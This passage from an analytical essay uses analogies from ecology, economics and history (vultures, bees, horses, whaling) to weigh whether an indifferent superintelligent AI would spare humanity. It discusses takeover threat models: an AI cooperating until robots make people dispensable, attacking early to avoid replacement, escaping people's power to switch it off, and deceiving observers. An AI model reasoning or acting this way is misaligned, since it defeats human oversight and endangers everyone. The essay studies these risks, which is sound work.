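Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, reply that Frank never tested whether infant deaths rose most where insecticide use rose most. He showed only that both rose after the disease arrived. Between the fourth and fifth years, insecticide use kept rising while the estimated effect on infant deaths fell. For most individual years, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it became statistically significant only when Frank grouped the years in pairs. Most of the critics work on pesticide safety for a German government institute, so they have reason to defend the current limits on pesticides, but their objections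 are sound. The objections are less damaging to the finding that farmers sprayed more, as one would expect once they had lost free pest control.

If the insecticide did harm infants, it was still a good substitute from the farmers' point of view, because they paid only for the chemical and the harm fell on their neighbours. An AI that didn't care about people would also choose substitutes without counting the harm to them, so a substitute that was terrible for people could still be good enough for the AI.

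### Redundant bees

No other Indian animal disposed of carcasses as well as the vultures did. More often, several species do the same job in an ecosystem, so the others can make up for the loss of one. Ecologists call this functional redundancy.

Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, combined 90 studies of bees in 1,394 crop fields on five continents. Wild bees added about $3,250 a hectare to the value of the crops, slightly more than managed honeybees did. But only 2 percent of the bee species in these regions made almost 80 percent of the visits to crop flowers. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44 percent of species were listed, but these made up only 0.3 percent of the bees on crops. A farmer who wanted only pollination could ignore nearly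 all the threatened species. The common species survive even where farming is intensive, and they were about three times as abundant where people had taken measures to help wildlife, such as planting wildflowers.

Wild bee pollination can therefore be very valuable even though most wild bee species contribute almost nothing to it. *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse in Europe*, a 2025 modelling study, estimates that losing all wild pollinators would cost the European Union €12.4 billion a year. This could justify spending €633 a hectare on a fifth of Europe's arable land. But many of the measures this spending would fund help only the insects that already visit fields.

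Rare bees might be useful as insurance in case the common ones died out. Kleijn and colleagues accept this for bees that can feed on crops, but many rare bees depend on other plants and wouldn't visit a crop even if the common bees disappeared. Each additional species also adds less insurance than the one before. If each species has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, one species leaves a 10 percent chance of no pollination. With two species the chance is 1 percent, and with three it is 0.1 percent, so a fourth adds very little. Heal describes a similar pattern in experiments by the ecologist David Tilman, in which plots with more types of plant grew more each year, but beyond a certain point further types made little difference.

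The arithmetic assumes that the species fail for different reasons. India had three common species of vulture, and the same drug caused all three populations to collapse.

### The coffee farm

A species that does a job well and has no substitute still loses its value if people stop wanting that job done. *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production* (Ricketts et al., 2004) describes two patches of forest beside a large coffee farm in Costa Rica. Bees from the forest increased coffee yields by 20 percent within about a kilometre and improved the quality of the beans. Their pollination was worth around $60,000 a year to the farm, or about $380 for each of the 157 hectares of forest. Clearing the forest for another use would have brought in roughly as much, so the farm had a good reason to leave it standing.

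Two years later, the ecologist Douglas McCauley reported in *Nature* that coffee prices had fallen and the farm had replaced its coffee with pineapple, which produces fruit without pollination. The value of the forest's bees to the farm fell from $60,000 a year to zero, although there were as many bees as before. McCauley argued that conservationists should defend nature for its own sake, because a forest that is profitable to keep one year may not be the next.

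The forest had other uses, such as storing carbon, but the farm's owners gained little from them because conservation payments were far below what the pollination had been worth.

### What machines still need people for

AI systems run on chips, and people make the chips, supply the electricity and repair the equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, both mining companies there had to stop work. People also mine copper, drive lorries, build data centres and maintain power stations. Machines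 already do much of this work, but people do the tasks that machines can't, and production can stop if even one of those tasks isn't done.

Data centres also wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected faults had interrupted the training of Llama 3, a language model, during a 54-day period on 16,384 chips. Software dealt with nearly all of them, usually by restarting the job, but it couldn't replace a broken chip. About half of the faults came from the chips or their memory. If all of those were permanent, 8 or 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would be gone in about eight years. Most power grids would probably fail much sooner, within days or weeks, if nobody ran them.

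An AI is self-sufficient if it could keep its hardware running, and make more of it, without humans. No current system is close to this. If an indifferent AI killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would eventually stop running, which would defeat almost any long-term goal. Its dependence on human work therefore gives it a reason to wait. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI with no real concern for people cooperates with them for years, then kills them in 2030, once there are enough robots to do without them.

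### How long the dependence might last

*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how an AI could become self-sufficient in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, giving expert instructions on the job to people with little training. Then robots would replace the workers, and automated factories would build more robots. During the first stage, people would be about as safe as honeybees are now, because the AI would need a large and reasonably healthy workforce.

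At the beginning of 2026, robots were far from ready to take over human work. In January, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was still in development and wasn't yet doing much useful work in the company's factories. The same month, Hyundai announced that Atlas, a robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start work at a car plant in Georgia in 2028. Atlas would begin by arranging parts in the right order, and Hyundai hoped to have it assembling components by 2030. Flat floors and repetitive tasks also make a car plant one of the easier places for a robot to work, much easier than a flooded mine where a pump needs repair.

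These plans may slip, as companies' plans for robots often have, but a superintelligence could speed them up. It might design a better robot in a few weeks, though it would still have to build and test it. The number of robots could then grow quickly. If a million capable robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI might not need ordinary robots. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he suggests that it could email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then bribe or persuade somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture would produce microscopic machines that could build others. Bacteria show that reproduction doesn't require mines or lorries, but they don't make computer chips, and nobody knows whether an AI could design such machines without years of experiments. If it could, a superintelligence might stop needing people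 very soon after it arrived.

### Who would be protected

The chip industry employs roughly 2 million people directly. If each of them depends on twenty others who supply materials, power, food and medical care, the total is 42 million people, or about half a percent of everyone alive. The true number may be higher, because the billions of people who buy phones and computers help pay for chip factories. But an AI could do without the part of the industry that serves those customers. Whatever the true number is, most children and retired people would not be among the workers it needed.

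The AI would still have a reason to spare many of the others as long as it relied on willing workers. An engineer whose family had just died would probably not come in to repair a turbine. That reason would disappear if the AI could force people to work or prevent them from learning what had happened elsewhere.

The AI also wouldn't have to replace the whole economy before it attacked. It would need enough robots, power and spare chips to survive while it built the rest, and existing chips might give it several years. It might even attack before it had enough of these if waiting seemed more dangerous. Suppose it expects its developers to discover its real aims and replace it, leaving it only a 5 percent chance of success if it waits. Attacking now would be the better choice even if it had only a 10 percent chance of surviving without people.

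### Why an AI would want to stop depending on people

Honeybees can't refuse to pollinate, but people who run a power station can switch it off. In terms of the earlier test, the work people do adds to *B*, the benefit of keeping them, while their ability to stop adds to *D*, the danger they pose. An AI might therefore prefer robots even if they did the work less well than people. (While it still needed the workers, they could use the same power to bargain.)

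An AI that wanted to be independent might not have to do much to get the robots, because companies are already trying to build them to save on labour and it could help those customers. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million by 1960, as farmers bought tractors. Unlike those horses, people are building their own replacements. The United States has more horses now than in 1960, mainly because people enjoy riding them, but an indifferent AI would have no such fondness for people.

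A cautious AI might wait longer because it couldn't be sure it had noticed everything people do for it. Few people had thought much about what vultures did until they were gone, and vultures breed too slowly for the loss to be easily reversed. Engineers have also misjudged what a self-sufficient system needs. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona with its own farm and a small rainforest, to live for two years without outside supplies. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers eventually had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing carbon dioxide that the plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen.

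An AI could make a similar mistake about people. But like the managers of Biosphere 2, it could make the mistake while help was still available, by running some mines, power stations and chip factories without human workers for a few years and correcting whatever went wrong. It would then have much less reason to fear that it had overlooked something.

### People as a backup

People could still be useful in an emergency after machines had taken over their ordinary work. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, imagines an AI keeping some people as caretakers in case a solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse disabled its robots. The best argument for this, which the vultures also illustrate, is that a backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the thing it replaces. A pulse that destroyed every circuit in a city would leave most people there physically unharmed.

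However, people whose food and water came from the AI's machines would soon be in trouble if the machines stopped. The AI could also keep spare robots, which need no food, in shielded vaults. A. Nobody concedes that an AI could almost certainly design something that did the caretakers' job, and thinks it unlikely that an AI would keep humans for this purpose. If it did, it would probably keep as few people as possible and decide which of them could have children. It would want them to be content, because unhappy caretakers might decide not to repair it.

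## People as trading partners

An AI that wanted its human caretakers to be content could pay them. If both sides gained from the trade, the AI would have a reason to keep people even if it wasn't fond of them, and it wouldn't need to use force. Conservation offers few parallels. Beekeepers, for example, feed their bees and take the honey without negotiating. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants.

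### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of AI, mostly rejects the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, which is that ants are too weak to be worth bargaining with. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into cracks, and people couldn't get that work by force, because killing the ants would end it. She roughly estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5 a day, they might keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

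Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what to do or make them understand that they'll get something in return, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. If people could explain to a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI could explain such things to people, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent it from trading with them.

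She also points out that ants have an advantage over humans as trading partners. They can do things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. One commenter on her argument listed four conditions for trade with an ant colony. People would have to be able to communicate with it with little effort, it would have to keep its bargains, and it would have to do some useful job reliably. The fourth condition was that people couldn't get the job done with fewer resources, for example by engineering ants that ate less and accepted a smaller share of the gains. The commenter thought that this condition would fail between a superintelligence and humans.

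Dogs show that communication doesn't always lead to trade. People can teach a dog to act in films, but the trainer keeps the fee and gives the dog a treat. Over thousands of years people turned wolves into animals that want to please them, which takes fewer resources than giving wolves what they might demand in return for their help. Dogs have become very numerous as a result, so this isn't the worst outcome for a species.

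Even people with no useful skills could offer to keep out of the AI's way. In return, the AI would give them at most the resources it would otherwise use to remove them, and that amount would fall as the AI grew stronger. Another commenter compared the offer to a demand by intruders for $1,000 to leave a country, when killing them would cost the country $20,000. The country would probably call this extortion and refuse, even though paying would be cheaper.

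### Comparative advantage

A more general argument for trade doesn't require the weaker side to be better at anything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who winds bobbins faster than the apprentice but still leaves the winding to the apprentice, because it would take time away from the loom. The apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding, which means giving up less of other goods for each bobbin wound. David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817.

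Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines two countries in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. One country is faster than the other at making both hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for hot dogs and 8 for buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 and 20). With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, so each country has 30 of both. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

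Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both better off, and in the example they trade at 2.

If the same reasoning applied to a superintelligence, it would gain by trading with people however much better it was at everything.

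### What the theorem assumes

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but says it relies on everyone's labour continuing to exist. In the example, both countries exist and keep their land before and after the trade, and Freedonia's only alternative to trading with Sylvania is to leave it alone.

Suppose Freedonia can also drive the Sylvanians out and settle its own workers on their land. In the 45 hours that Sylvanians would have spent making 45 hot dogs, Freedonians could make 75. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, so conquest could easily be more profitable unless the war was expensive. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who colonised the Americas. They could have gained from trading with the people who lived there, but the land was often worth more to them than trade.

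The theorem also doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay about what the decline of the horse implies for workers, shows why with a farm example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. If the farmer has 3 acres to plough each day, the horse should plough one of them, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

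If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds a dollar a day. If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Comparative advantage shows that a population brings some benefit, but it leaves out the rest of the earlier test: the population's upkeep, the other uses of its land, and anything that could replace it. For an AI, the upkeep of people would include the sunlight that grows their food.

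### What happened to horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether machines could displace humans as they had displaced horses (Fortune, 2026). For a long time, though, horses had benefited from new technology. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, yet canals didn't reduce the overall demand for horses, because people sent more goods once transport was cheaper. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

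In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that human progress raised the demand for horses for most of the nearly 6,000 years that people have kept them. He says that people in the nineteenth century wrongly predicted that canals, railways and bicycles would cause the horse's decline, but that the decline did eventually come. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007) gives more detail on the American decline mentioned earlier.

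| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

Meanwhile, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Tractors were faster, and a 1943 study of southern farms found that replacing mules with a tractor could cut operating expenses per acre by up to half.

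Economists often argue that workers who lose their jobs to machines will find others, because cheaper goods leave consumers with more money to spend. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the same argument should have applied to horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. Cheaper feed probably slowed the horses' decline, but they also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors did little to make cheaper. Horses may even have become less productive once cities rebuilt their streets for cars. People could also become less productive in a company staffed mostly by AI systems, where their colleagues exchanged messages faster than a person could read them.

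Yudkowsky writes of horses going to glue factories, but slaughter explains only part of the decline. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that the number of horses killed for animal food in inspected plants equaled 6 percent of the fall in population in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, attribute partly to affection. Lowenstein comments that people were fond of horses, but not enough to keep using vast areas of land to feed them. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to let them live out their lives.

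### Whether people are different from horses

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons for expecting people to avoid the fate of horses. One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every task. AI, by contrast, might be worth a thousand people at programming but only two at some other job, so people could specialise in the work where they were least far behind. Tabarrok accepts that this raises what people produce but not necessarily what they earn, because the goods they make could become very cheap.

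The historical record doesn't fit his account of horses very well. Csorba's figures show that in 1956 horses still pulled corn and cotton planters on about 12 percent of the land those machines sowed, but did only about 2.5 percent of disk harrowing, which is heavier work. This is partly because the farms that still used horses were mostly small. Horses therefore seem to have been better suited to some jobs than others, but their numbers kept falling.

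Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology. A farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't, which is why farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper. In a comment below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author suggests a simple model for testing this idea. With the usual values, total output is

$$Y = A\,L^{2/3}M^{1/3} + B\,N$$

where *L* is the number of human workers, *M* is the equipment they use, and *N* is the equipment that works without them. *A* and *B* measure how good the two kinds of technology are. Investors buy whichever kind of equipment earns more, so as *B* improves they spend less on equipment for people, and wages fall unless *A* improves too.

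In this model, wages hold steady only if *A* grows at least a third as fast as *B*. If machines that work alone improved by 12 percent a year, the technology that people use would have to improve by at least 4 percent a year. The author supposes that it will keep improving by only 1 or 2 percent, in which case wages would eventually fall below the cost of living. But the model doesn't show that this has to happen, because developers could put more effort into tools for people.

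The third reason is that people own the AI systems and will spend the profits on things that other people make. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, develops this part of the argument in *You are not a horse* (2026). He describes two opposite effects of automation on employment. Firms replace workers with machines, but their products also become cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere. Power looms reduced the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers rose for decades because people bought much more cloth. Once people had nearly all the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced textile employment.

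Albrecht calculates a minimum share of income that workers might still receive. Suppose AI takes over all but 15 percent of the economy, and people spend that 15 percent on things like surgery, elder care and live music. If at least 30 percent of that spending pays for human work, workers receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent of all income. If workers receive about 60 percent today, this smaller share would give them the same total once the economy was a little over 13 times as large.

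The economist Philip Trammell doubts that people would keep spending 15 percent this way. In Albrecht's summary, Trammell compares human services to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from 50 percent to under 20 percent as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. AI could keep inventing new things to buy for ever. Albrecht replies that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of the past shift in spending towards services, which suggests that richer people want services for their own sake and aren't just responding to prices.

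This disagreement is about whether demand for human work would fall to zero, which is how Albrecht defines going the way of the horse. But demand for horses' work didn't fall to zero, since there were still about three million horses and mules in 1960. Survival depends on whether people can earn enough to outbid machines for land and energy.

Tabarrok and Albrecht mainly describe an economy in which people own the machines and decide what to buy. If an indifferent AI owned everything, it would have no reason to pay for live music or elder care, so Albrecht's 15 percent could fall to zero and Tabarrok's third reason would no longer apply.

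### An AI that taxes people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes an indifferent AI. In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc for making paperclips, and people own the zinc. The AI buys it as long as governments can punish the AI for stealing and punishing it is worth the trouble. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and that people can't escape from it.

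Such an AI never pays for zinc, because it can just take it. But if it takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce more next year, so the AI might do better to take only part of what they produce each year. Thompson calls this taxation, though people get nothing in return. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has a stake in its prosperity.

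Let *S* be the AI's gain from taking everything now (not the value of a substitute, as in the earlier test), *s* its yearly gain afterwards, and *T* the yearly tax. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on next year, so that at 0.9 a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain this year. Taxing for ever is then worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). The AI prefers to tax if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

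Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$$

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything. The left side is what it would lose next year by taking everything, discounted because next year counts for less. If *S* is 20, *s* is 1 and *T* is 4, the AI taxes people when *δ* is at least 16/19, or about 0.84. A less patient AI takes everything, much as Clark's impatient owner sells off a slow-growing stock.

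Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could make backups of itself and wouldn't have a natural lifespan. He thinks it might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, so that people would invest more. He also warns against a proposal to make AI safer by designing it to care only about the near future. Such an AI might be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but if it did become powerful, it would have more reason to plunder.

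The people in this model may not be free. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. This reasoning protects people only if they produce more than they need to live on. The AI might protect children as future workers, but people too old or ill to work would be safe only while it needed willing workers.

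### Rival AIs and payment in advance

Thompson also considers several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory. If one takes everything, people can move to another that takes less, so the AIs in effect compete for people by stealing less from them. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, but *s* is now what an AI collects after people have left, and *T* is what it collects if it takes little enough that they stay.

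This works only if people can leave and the AIs don't collude to stop them, which would depend partly on whether the AIs could trust one another. It also assumes that people are worth attracting. Lowenstein doubts that competition among AIs would protect people, and his comparison with horses suggests one reason. Farmers competed too, and those who kept horses when tractors were cheaper were at a disadvantage. Competition makes it harder to keep any population that costs more than it brings in.

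Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to deal with people, perhaps because many AIs dispute the same territory. If people build up a large stock of zinc, the AI takes it all. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI has almost nothing to take and can get more only by paying in advance. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's study of how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

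The AI pays in advance if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is what the trade is worth to it, *I* is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* is the weight it puts on goods that arrive later. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, *β* must be at least 0.8. Once paid, people deliver the zinc, because the AI would take the little they have if they didn't.

Thompson says that an AI can't steal what doesn't exist yet. That is true of goods people haven't made, but the zinc ore is already in the ground. An AI with its own mining machines could take the mine, and people's threat to stop digging would then have no effect. The model omits this possibility because it assumes the AI can make deals with people or ignore them, but can't do their work itself.

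### When replacing people is an option

Thompson's model can be extended by letting the AI replace people with machines. This extension isn't part of his paper. Suppose that the AI pays a one-off cost *K* to replace people, and the machines then yield *R* a year from the same resources, after paying for their own upkeep. Replacing people is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) − *K*, and taxing them is still worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). The AI prefers replacement when

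$$\frac{R - T}{1 - \delta} > K$$

If *T* is 4, *R* is 5 and *K* is 50, the machines yield 1 a year more than people do. That extra 1 a year is worth more than *K* only if *δ* is above 0.98. With *S* still at 20 and *s* still at 1, the three choices are worth the following amounts.

| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 8 | −40 |
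| 0.9 | 29 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 119 | 400 | 450 |

In this example, people are safe only if the AI discounts the future at between about 2 and 19 percent a year. A less patient AI would plunder them, and a more patient one would replace them for the same reason that a patient landowner might pay to clear a forest. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AI would then be only half right, since such an AI would be more likely to plunder people but less likely to replace them.

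These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends most on whether *R* is larger than *T*. If it isn't, the AI never gains by replacing people, however patient it is. But *R* can be larger even if the machines produce less than people do. Suppose people produce 10 a year and need 6 to live and keep working, which leaves 4 for the AI. Machines that produced only 7 but needed 2 for upkeep would leave it 5.

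New technology could raise both *R* and *T*, because the AI could give people better tools, as Tabarrok expects, but would probably also lower *K*. An AI with a *δ* of 0.95 wouldn't pay 50 for an extra 1 a year, but it would pay anything below 20. If *K* halved every five years, it would fall below 20 within seven years, and the AI could go on taxing people until then. Replacing people might also let the AI take their property. If that property was worth 15, the net cost of replacing them in the original example would fall from 50 to 35, and the threshold for *δ* would fall from 0.98 to about 0.97.

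All of this assumes that people and machines compete for the same resources. If the AI could build the machines somewhere else without running short of anything, it could collect both *R* and *T*. It would have to choose between people and machines only once it wanted the land and energy that people were using.

Thompson doesn't include replacing people as an option, but he gives a reason why an AI might not want to. Even an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might leave the work to them, he says, because it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. The master weaver leaves the bobbins to the apprentice for the same reason, but that reason depends on there being only one master. An AI could build more computers, or a simple machine that mined zinc with little computing power, and it would then compare the cost of trading with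 people to the cost of that machine.

He also briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI, which he argues would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect of its own projects, for example through pollution. People could then bribe it to do less harm, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. However, the AI would accept a bribe only if people had something it wanted and couldn't more easily take or make for itself. People might have little to offer except a promise not to build a rival, and the AI would have to believe it.

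## Reputation with other powerful agents

People with nothing to trade may still be safe if someone more powerful can see how they are treated. For example, a landlord might mend a poor tenant's roof because his richer tenants would hear about the leak and leave. His reason is reputational, meaning that he treats one person well because others will find out and treat him accordingly.

Reputation protects a population only if the observers care what happens to it and can find out. They must also be able to reward or punish the agent, and deceiving them must take more resources than sparing the population would. Let *G* be what the agent gains if an observer treats it well, for example by trading with it or leaving it in peace. Let *h* be the chance of good treatment if the agent spares the population, and *k* the chance if it doesn't. In the earlier test, reputation then adds

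$$(h - k)\,G$$

to *B*, the benefit of keeping the population. If the observers don't care or never find out, *h* and *k* are equal and reputation adds nothing, however powerful the observers are. A convincing lie raises *k* to the level of *h* and has the same effect.

### How outside pressure affected whaling

For decades, whaling nations could easily lie to one another because each country put its own inspectors on its ships. Between 1948 and 1973, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere but reported 2,710 to the International Whaling Commission, through which member states regulate whaling. Foreign observers began sailing with the fleets in 1972, and most of the false reporting stopped.

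In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Members could opt out by objecting, and Japan objected. The United States had two laws for punishing countries that undermined the commission. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 lets the president ban imports of their fish, and Congress later extended it to other products. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 requires the government to cut the amount of fish they may catch in American waters by at least half. The fish that Japanese boats were catching off Alaska were worth far more to Japan than its whales. In 1984 Japan promised to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States agreed not to use these laws against it. Conservation groups sued to force immediate sanctions, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four.

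The threat soon lost its force, because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds. Japan had begun killing whales under an exemption for scientific research, and in 1988 the United States responded by cutting off its fishing rights, but by then Japan had almost none left. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The American government formally declared that Norway was undermining the commission, but President Clinton imposed no sanctions. Norwegian whalers still kill several hundred minke whales in most years. The United States imposed its first import ban under the Pelly Amendment in 1994, against Taiwan, over the trade in rhino horn and tiger bone.

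In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme didn't qualify as research. Japan redesigned the programme and resumed it the following year. After the International Whaling Commission rejected its proposal to resume some commercial whaling, Japan left the commission in 2019 and began hunting commercially in its own waters. Several governments complained, but none imposed trade sanctions. Japan did stop hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer claim the research exemption, and its yearly quota fell from just over 600 whales to just under 400. These reductions may show that Japan still had some concern for its reputation, although the Antarctic hunt was also expensive and few Japanese people still ate whale.

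Reputation therefore protected whales best while another country controlled something that Japan wanted more than whaling. A superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth might not want anything that another agent on Earth controlled.

### Why the observers cared

The pressure on Japan came partly from many governments whose voters thought it was wrong to kill whales even if they were plentiful. By the early 1990s, the commission's scientists had worked out how to set catches that wouldn't endanger a population. The member states still refused to adopt the method, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest in 1993. Japan's reason for restraint was instrumental, but it depended on Americans and others who valued whales for their own sake.

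Investors' response to environmental damage seems to depend on other people's values in a similar way. In *Do Investors Care about Biodiversity?* (2024), Alexandre Garel and colleagues estimated how much about 2,100 companies harmed nature through land use, pollution and greenhouse gases. Between 2019 and 2022, the size of this harm didn't on average explain the returns on the companies' shares. But in October 2021, governments meeting in Kunming, China, promised to reverse the loss of biodiversity, and shares in the most harmful companies lost value over the next few days. From then on, investors seem to have demanded higher returns for holding such shares. Garel and colleagues think investors feared new regulations and lawsuits. If so, investors didn't have to care about nature themselves, as long as they expected governments to act on behalf of people who did.

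But observers don't always need to care about the victim to react to how it was treated. In 1841 and 1842, eight American states stopped paying interest on their bonds, many of which belonged to British investors. When the federal government tried to borrow in Europe in 1842, bankers turned it away, although it hadn't missed a payment itself. The bankers were lenders too, and could easily imagine going unpaid.

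In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Lakota, breaking a treaty it had signed nine years earlier. European investors went on lending to Americans, presumably because they didn't expect to be treated like the Lakota. Similarly, how an AI's treatment of people affected its reputation with other agents would depend on whether those agents valued people or thought they might one day be in the same position.

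### Other AIs on Earth

In their open letter to a future superintelligence, Miller and his co-authors say that the superintelligence may have to deal with other powerful AIs. If it killed people and took their possessions, the other AIs might conclude that it didn't respect property and refuse to trade with it. Chakrabarti (2025), who revised the letter, adds that respecting property is advisable unless the AI is certain that it will dominate.

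AIs on the same planet could easily observe one another and retaliate quickly, but they might not care how one of them treated people. An AI could honour every agreement with other AIs and break every agreement with people, and its partners might still trust it as completely as European bankers trusted the United States while it broke treaties with Native American nations. The other AIs might even have helped it take human property. If several AIs divided that property and each kept to its share, they would learn that they could rely on one another.

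A better argument is that an AI can't be sure of remaining as strong as its partners. An AI that expects to fall behind would benefit from a rule protecting weaker agents, and might want others to follow it. But that rule might not cover humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. People who try the experiment rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow. An AI could likewise choose rules that protect weak AIs but not humans.

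Miller's letter also raises the possibility that another group has already built an AI that shares human values, and that this AI is hiding. A hostile AI that couldn't rule this out would have a reason to be careful, because the hidden AI would care about people. But somebody would have to know how to build such an AI, and it would have to be strong enough to retaliate. The hostile AI would also have less to fear the longer it searched without finding one.

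### Aliens

An AI with no rivals on Earth might still meet some in space. Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed a model to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations. In this model, some civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, so the light from their expansion arrives only shortly before they do. Hanson and colleagues estimate that there is perhaps one such civilisation per million galaxies, and that one descended from humans would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The model relies on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are, but an AI could have a reason to care about its reputation even if it only thought such a meeting was possible.

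Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens would be more willing to cooperate with an AI that had treated its creators well, especially if the aliens had themselves evolved biologically. Humans could also act as ambassadors. Chakrabarti imagines the AI showing the Earth to visitors as a beautiful garden. Both letters add that aliens may already be watching. On this view, they have tolerated life on Earth so far but might object if an AI wiped it out. However, they would also have tolerated several mass extinctions and two world wars, so they may not be inclined to defend anyone.

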